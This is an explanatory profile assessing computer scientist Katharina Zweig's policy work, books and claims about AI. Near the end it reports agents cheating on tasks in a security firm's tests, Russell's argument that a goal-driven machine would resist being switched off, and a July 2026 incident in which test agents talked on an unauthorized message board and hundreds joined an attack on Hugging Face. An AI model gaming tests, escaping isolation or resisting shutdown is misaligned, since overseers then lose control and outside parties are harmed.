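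The Enquete Commission's recommendations were joint positions, and none can be credited to Zweig alone. The idea of graded rules resembles the scheme she and Krafft had published in January 2019, but by 2020 it was also in the European Commission's white paper on AI, on which the Enquete Commission explicitly built. The Enquete members also warned against expecting human learning or judgement from a machine just because people use those words for it. This is one of Zweig's themes, but Alexander Filipović, a professional ethicist and fellow member, could equally have raised it.

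The members attached 71 dissenting statements and 6 replies to the report. Whether Zweig signed any of the dissents is unconfirmed.

Lothar Schröder, a former board member of the service workers' union ver.di, scored the result against 21 union demands. He found 15 fully met, four partly met and two unmet, one of which was the protection of whistleblowers. He counted the demand for a compulsory check for dangers before anyone uses an AI system as met. That is generous, because the text limits requirements to high-risk uses, though somebody does have to examine a system to find out whether its use is high-risk.

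Part of the report dated quickly, as ChatGPT appeared two years later. The commission had covered only "weak" AI that was in use or realistic within a few years, and had considered anything close to human abilities very unlikely in the short or medium term.

Zweig may still hold some of these posts in 2026, but her membership of the Enquete Commission ended with its work in 2020. The OECD still listed her in January 2026, but under her university's former name, TU Kaiserslautern, which it dropped in 2023, so the entry may be out of date. A table on her own page gives start dates but no end dates for the advisory board, the Plattform and the consumer network. It also shows the Enquete Commission as current, so it is weak evidence that she still holds the other three posts. The state's science ministry still counted her as an AI ambassador in January 2022, but whether she remains one is unconfirmed.

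### The Abt Jerusalem Prize and the Cross of Merit

Zweig received the Abt Jerusalem Prize on 24 June 2022 at the Riddagshausen monastery church in Braunschweig. Four institutions, including the city's technical university and the regional Protestant church, award the €5,000 prize for outstanding scholarly contributions to the dialogue between the humanities, the natural sciences and engineering. It is named after the abbot Friedrich Wilhelm Jerusalem (1709–1789), who helped found the college that grew into the university and is remembered for reconciling faith with reason.

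Zweig received the prize because her research and teaching consistently cross disciplines, according to the press release, Klee's *Auszeichnung für Katharina Zweig* (2022). One example is the Center for Ethics and the Digital Society, which she founded in 2020 with the philosopher Karen Joisten. Joisten spoke at the symposium before the ceremony, along with a computer scientist and a theologian. In her own lecture, Zweig asked whether the age of AI might be an age of the humanities and social sciences.

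On 1 October 2025 Federal President Frank-Walter Steinmeier presented her and 24 others with honours for the Day of German Unity. She received the Cross of Merit on Ribbon, a grade of Germany's national order often given to first-time recipients. *Steinmeier presents awards on the Day of German Unity* (2025) mentions people who had helped to shape the digital transformation, a description that fits her. RPTU attributed the honour to her contributions to the responsible development, teaching and use of computer science and to the dialogue between science and society, citing the degree, her popular books and her advice to political committees.

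In the same announcement, RPTU calls her a professor in its Department of Computer Science without naming a special field. In 2022, the Braunschweig press release still listed her chair as "graph theory and analysis of complex networks". London Speaker Bureau, however, advertises her as a professor of artificial intelligence.

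## What does she say about language models and superintelligence, and does it hold up?

Zweig explains artificial intelligence to the general public mainly through three books, which the Munich publisher Heyne published in 2019, 2023 and 2025. ChatGPT appeared between the first two. Much of what she now says about language models extends her earlier argument about software that judges people.

### Three books

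MIT Press published Zweig's 2019 book *Ein Algorithmus hat kein Taktgefühl* ("An algorithm has no tact") in English as *Awkward Intelligence* in 2022. The book opens with a chapter on robot judges with poor judgement. Zweig accepts that AI can process more data than any person could, but she shows that it is often no better than guesswork at predicting whether an offender will commit another crime.

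In a March 2022 interview, Deutsche Bank's *In critical areas, AI does not work today*, she gave two reasons for keeping AI away from such tasks. The first was poor accuracy, since predicting people's behaviour was beyond the state of research. The second was a matter of principle. She said autonomous weapons violate the presumption of innocence and would be unacceptable even if 99.99 percent of their decisions were correct. Better software can overcome only the first objection. The bank's profile also calls Trusted AI, the company on Krafft's 2019 title slide, her start-up. It helps firms buy or develop trustworthy AI, so she has a business interest in the view that AI needs checking.

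The title of Zweig's *Die KI war's!* (2023) means "The AI did it!", an excuse she wants to take away from people. She uses current cases to explain how readers can recognize and contest wrong decisions by software.

Zweig's third book, *Weiß die KI, dass sie nichts weiß?* (2025) ("Does the AI know that it knows nothing?"), covers language models, AI systems that are trained on text and produce text. She describes an experiment from the winter of 2022 in which she had ChatGPT write a thank-you letter. It addressed the recipient with the formal "Sie". She asked it to use the familiar "du" throughout, which in German also means changing the verbs, and it did so without mistakes. If a person had done this, she would have said that the person had understood her. The book is about whether one may say the same of the machine.

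Zweig says that a small camp of experts considers language models "stochastic parrots" that repeat the words people use in a given context, while a much larger camp sees the first signs of thought in them. Her own view is somewhere between the two. She writes that the machines can't summarize, compare, understand or judge in the full human sense, but can do parts of each. She therefore puts a tilde, scientists' sign for "approximately", in front of such verbs, so that a computer "~understands" a request. She adds that most of what the machines do is not extremely far from what humans do.

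She is just as careful about language models' errors, which she prefers to call "confabulations" rather than the usual "hallucinations", because a hallucination is a false perception. Psychologists say that patients confabulate when they invent things and believe them at that moment. Her examples include an American lawyer whose firm was fined $5,000 after he relied on court cases that ChatGPT had made up. She concedes that these errors came from an old version. A later one impressed her greatly by helping a blind man hail an available taxi through his phone's camera.

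The book's main practical advice concerns AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks in a user's name. Zweig strongly advises against giving an agent a credit card to book a trip to Iceland, for example, because it would have to understand the traveller and think about the task before anyone could trust it. Her advice holds up better than her reason for it. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, by the security firm Gray Swan (December 2026), tested how often agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios and found rates from 0.8 percent of runs for the best model to 62.8 percent for the worst. An agent that finds a way around the rules has usually understood quite a lot about the task, but giving it a credit card may still be a bad idea.

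### The graded essay

In mid-November 2025, Zweig gave a public talk in Heilbronn on whether machines make better decisions than people. According to *Humans Still Call the Shots*, a report by the organizer, TUM Campus Heilbronn, she said AI should never make decisions, predict risks or grade school essays.

Older grading software shows the problem most clearly. E-rater, a program that scores essays in the TOEFL English test, counts features such as modal verbs and certain types of subordinate clause. It first analyses 250 to 300 essays that teachers have already marked to find which features go with high marks. Suppose the best of these essays often contain the word "although", because their writers considered objections. A new essay with "although" in every paragraph but no argument might then score well. Its score would look like a judgement because it is on the same scale as the teachers'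 marks, but nobody would have considered whether the essay was convincing, as the teachers did with the sample essays.

The Heilbronn report applies this description to language models, which it presents as trained to measure word choice and sentence length. That is wrong, or at least much too simple. A language model learns to continue text, and a current one can point out that an essay's third paragraph contradicts its first, which it couldn't do by measuring sentence length. The marks it gives can therefore reflect content. Zweig's main point still holds, though. A model asked for an assessment produces the kind of text found in assessments, and a sensible-sounding comment doesn't prove that the mark follows from it.

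In Heilbronn she cited an experiment in which none of the AI's suggestions for improving an essay suited it, but one essay is weak evidence. *Automatisierte Korrektur mit KI?* (2026) provides more evidence from controlled tests of two grading tools, FelloFish and Edaira, on simulated pupils' essays. The tools gave identical texts considerably different marks, and following their suggestions did not reliably improve the mark. The tools also tended to give higher marks to essays that copied their suggested wording than to essays that made equivalent changes in other words.

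This preference for copied wording supports Zweig most directly, because a teacher judging the content has no reason to share it. The unstable marks are a good reason not to use the tools, but they are weaker evidence about judgement. Teachers also disagree with one another, and a program could give consistent marks without judging the content, for example by only counting commas.

### Proofs and diagnoses

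Zweig also said in Heilbronn that machines have no intelligence comparable to humans' and cannot adapt to changing situations. She put it more strongly in SAATKORN's interview *How Dangerous Is AI in Recruiting*, online by early April 2026, where the host quotes her as saying that people read intelligence into the machine although it has none. That statement is hard to reconcile with the "approximately" in her book.

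Sarah Spiekermann, a professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, takes a similar view to Zweig's. In Profil's *Sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025), Spiekermann calls language models bluffers and compares them to a student who knows little but talks eloquently in the exam.

The comparison to a bluffing student does not account for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it in November 2026. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but the achievement is still far beyond eloquent association.

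Another counterexample comes from medicine. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI had its system and generalist physicians work through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

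Zweig's book contains a good argument against her later wording. She likes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's description of AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Proving the Riemann hypothesis surely qualifies. She also observes that people stop calling something AI once machines can do it, as happened with pocket calculators and chess programs. Anyone who now decides that proofs never needed intelligence is doing the same. One could reply that "intelligence" means conscious understanding, which a proof wouldn't demonstrate, but then we can infer little about what a machine can do from its lack of intelligence.

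Her claim about adaptation has also weakened. In Heilbronn she described a complaints bot that asked for an American phone number. When she explained that European numbers are different, it asked for the last ten digits. This is a fair criticism of that bot, but other systems do better. Krishna Gummadi, who studies AI systems, told the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft that his team had watched how language models responded when a calculator gave them a suspicious result. Their responses varied widely. One model made its own rough estimate, concluded that the calculator must be wrong and considered whether to tell the user.

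A year before the Riemann proof, Zweig advised in Heilbronn, "Only use AI systems whose quality you can verify". She could reply to the proof and the diagnoses with this rule, but she gave it as general advice and did not apply it there to mathematics or medicine, so the reply is a reconstruction.

If Claude produced a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody would have to trust Claude to accept it, because a simple program could check each step and people would only need to make sure that the final statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Researchers can test a diagnostic system on old cases with known answers and count how often it is right. The right answer for a new patient is still unknown, but the doctor can at least rely on that record. Essays have no answer key, so researchers can only compare a grading program's marks with those of teachers, and software such as E-rater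 can match teachers' marks without basing them on the same qualities.

This is a good defence of her advice on when to use AI, but it doesn't support her claim about intelligence, because how easy a proof is to check doesn't show how much intelligence it took to find.

### Who decides, and who answers for it?

Risk predictions fit the rule less neatly than essays do. She and Krafft have explained that researchers can compare predictions of reoffending with what the offenders later did. This check is incomplete, because if a high score keeps someone in prison, nobody finds out what that person would have done outside. Still, a program could in principle pass it, and under her rule a court might then use the program. The rule alone therefore doesn't justify "never". In the 2022 interview, she did call the use of AI in courtrooms problematic for fundamental reasons, an objection that would remain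 however accurate the software became.

Hiring is more like the essay. In the SAATKORN interview, Zweig treated decisions about applicants as value judgements, which she thinks machines are especially bad at. An employer can measure whether new staff stay for two years, but that doesn't settle whether they were the right people to hire.

She also insists that somebody must take responsibility for what the machine produces. "That's technology, there's no entity behind it", she said in Heilbronn. A program can't pay damages or feel ashamed. This demand for responsibility is the most durable part of her position, because it concerns what people should do and no benchmark can refute it.

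But taking responsibility for a result is different from making each decision. A doctor who looks at the AI's diagnosis but keeps her own whenever the two differ would be right about 36 times in 100 on the diagnostic study's very hard cases, however good the AI is. To benefit from the AI, she must sometimes accept an answer she would not have reached herself. The hospital can still be responsible for choosing the system, monitoring its errors and compensating patients. Zweig's case for having a responsible person is therefore stronger than her case against letting a machine decide.

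### Jobs and the boom

In Heilbronn, Zweig also argued against the fear that AI will take people's jobs. She expects new jobs to appear and existing ones to be harder to automate than people think. By her estimate, routine work has always filled about a fifth of people's time, and machines will probably do four fifths of it. That comes to 16 percent of all working time, enough for an office of 25 people to do its present work with 21. Whether the other four keep their jobs depends on how much extra work the office finds.

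American data from late 2026 are mixed. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI since May 2023, a small number for an economy that size. But layoffs may be the wrong thing to count. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The gap comes from people whom companies never hired, and the study names AI only as a possible cause. Zweig is right so far that machines haven't widely replaced people, but young people looking for a first office job may have more reason to worry than her estimate suggests.

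The only source for her forecast about the language model boom is the SAATKORN host, who published two versions of it. In the English text, she is "convinced" that the hype will collapse. The German text says only that the hype might not last. Both mention her fear that a collapse would hurt other, more valuable kinds of AI. She wrote in 2025 that language models themselves will not disappear and that, at their best, they will change an enormous amount.

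No collapse had come by early December 2026. The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year before. But its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it took in. Fortune (December 2026) reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* that its annualized revenue then stayed at roughly $50 billion for two months.

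The evidence on adoption is also mixed. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to the Census Bureau figures in Fortune's article on layoffs. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit had stalled at 37 percent. Customers clearly want the product, which counts against the idea that AI is all hype. Investors could still lose a great deal if revenue grows more slowly than they have assumed. The forecast is hard to prove wrong because it has no date, and these figures don't settle it.

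### Superintelligence

Zweig has said much less about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Early in her 2025 book, she reports a forecast by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI could reach that level within a few years, solve the climate problem and discover all the laws of physics. She notes that he has his own interests, but in that passage she neither accepts nor rejects the forecast. She then lists people who warn of machines that could do everything humans can, including Geoffrey Hinton and Nick Bostrom, and quotes an open letter whose signatories asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilization. She comments that people have considered AI dangerous for decades, and that this has more to do with humans than with the systems.

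That remark is about fear, and she could make it whether or not she thinks superintelligence is possible. The Heilbronn report says she sees AI as a useful helper and "not as a superintelligence that should be trusted blindly". This is the organizer's wording, and it concerns blind trust in today's systems. Whether Zweig believes superintelligence can exist remains unconfirmed.

According to the report, Zweig counters the fear that AI will "kill us humans" by arguing that machines lack comparable intelligence and can't adapt. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the first signatories of the letter she quotes, takes that fear seriously. In a January interview with Handelsblatt, *„Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden“* (2026), he demanded that companies prove such systems safe and beneficial, but admitted that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aeroplane.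 He argues in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a capable machine with a badly chosen goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. The machine needs no consciousness or malice for this, so Zweig's point that there is no entity behind the technology doesn't answer him.

Theresa Züger, a German AI researcher, is closer to Zweig's view. In September 2026 she told Bergt (2026), in *KI-Forscherin Theresa Züger*, that technology bosses who talk about the end of humanity want to shift responsibility, and she called irresponsibility the main problem. Some of these bosses may well have that motive, but it wouldn't make the danger unreal, and it hardly applies to Russell, who wants the companies to bear the burden of proof.

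Both sides can cite an incident from July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. The agents were far from superintelligent, but they adapted rather well to their situation, which weakens Zweig's reason for reassurance. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, so a court may now have to decide which people are accountable for what the agents did.
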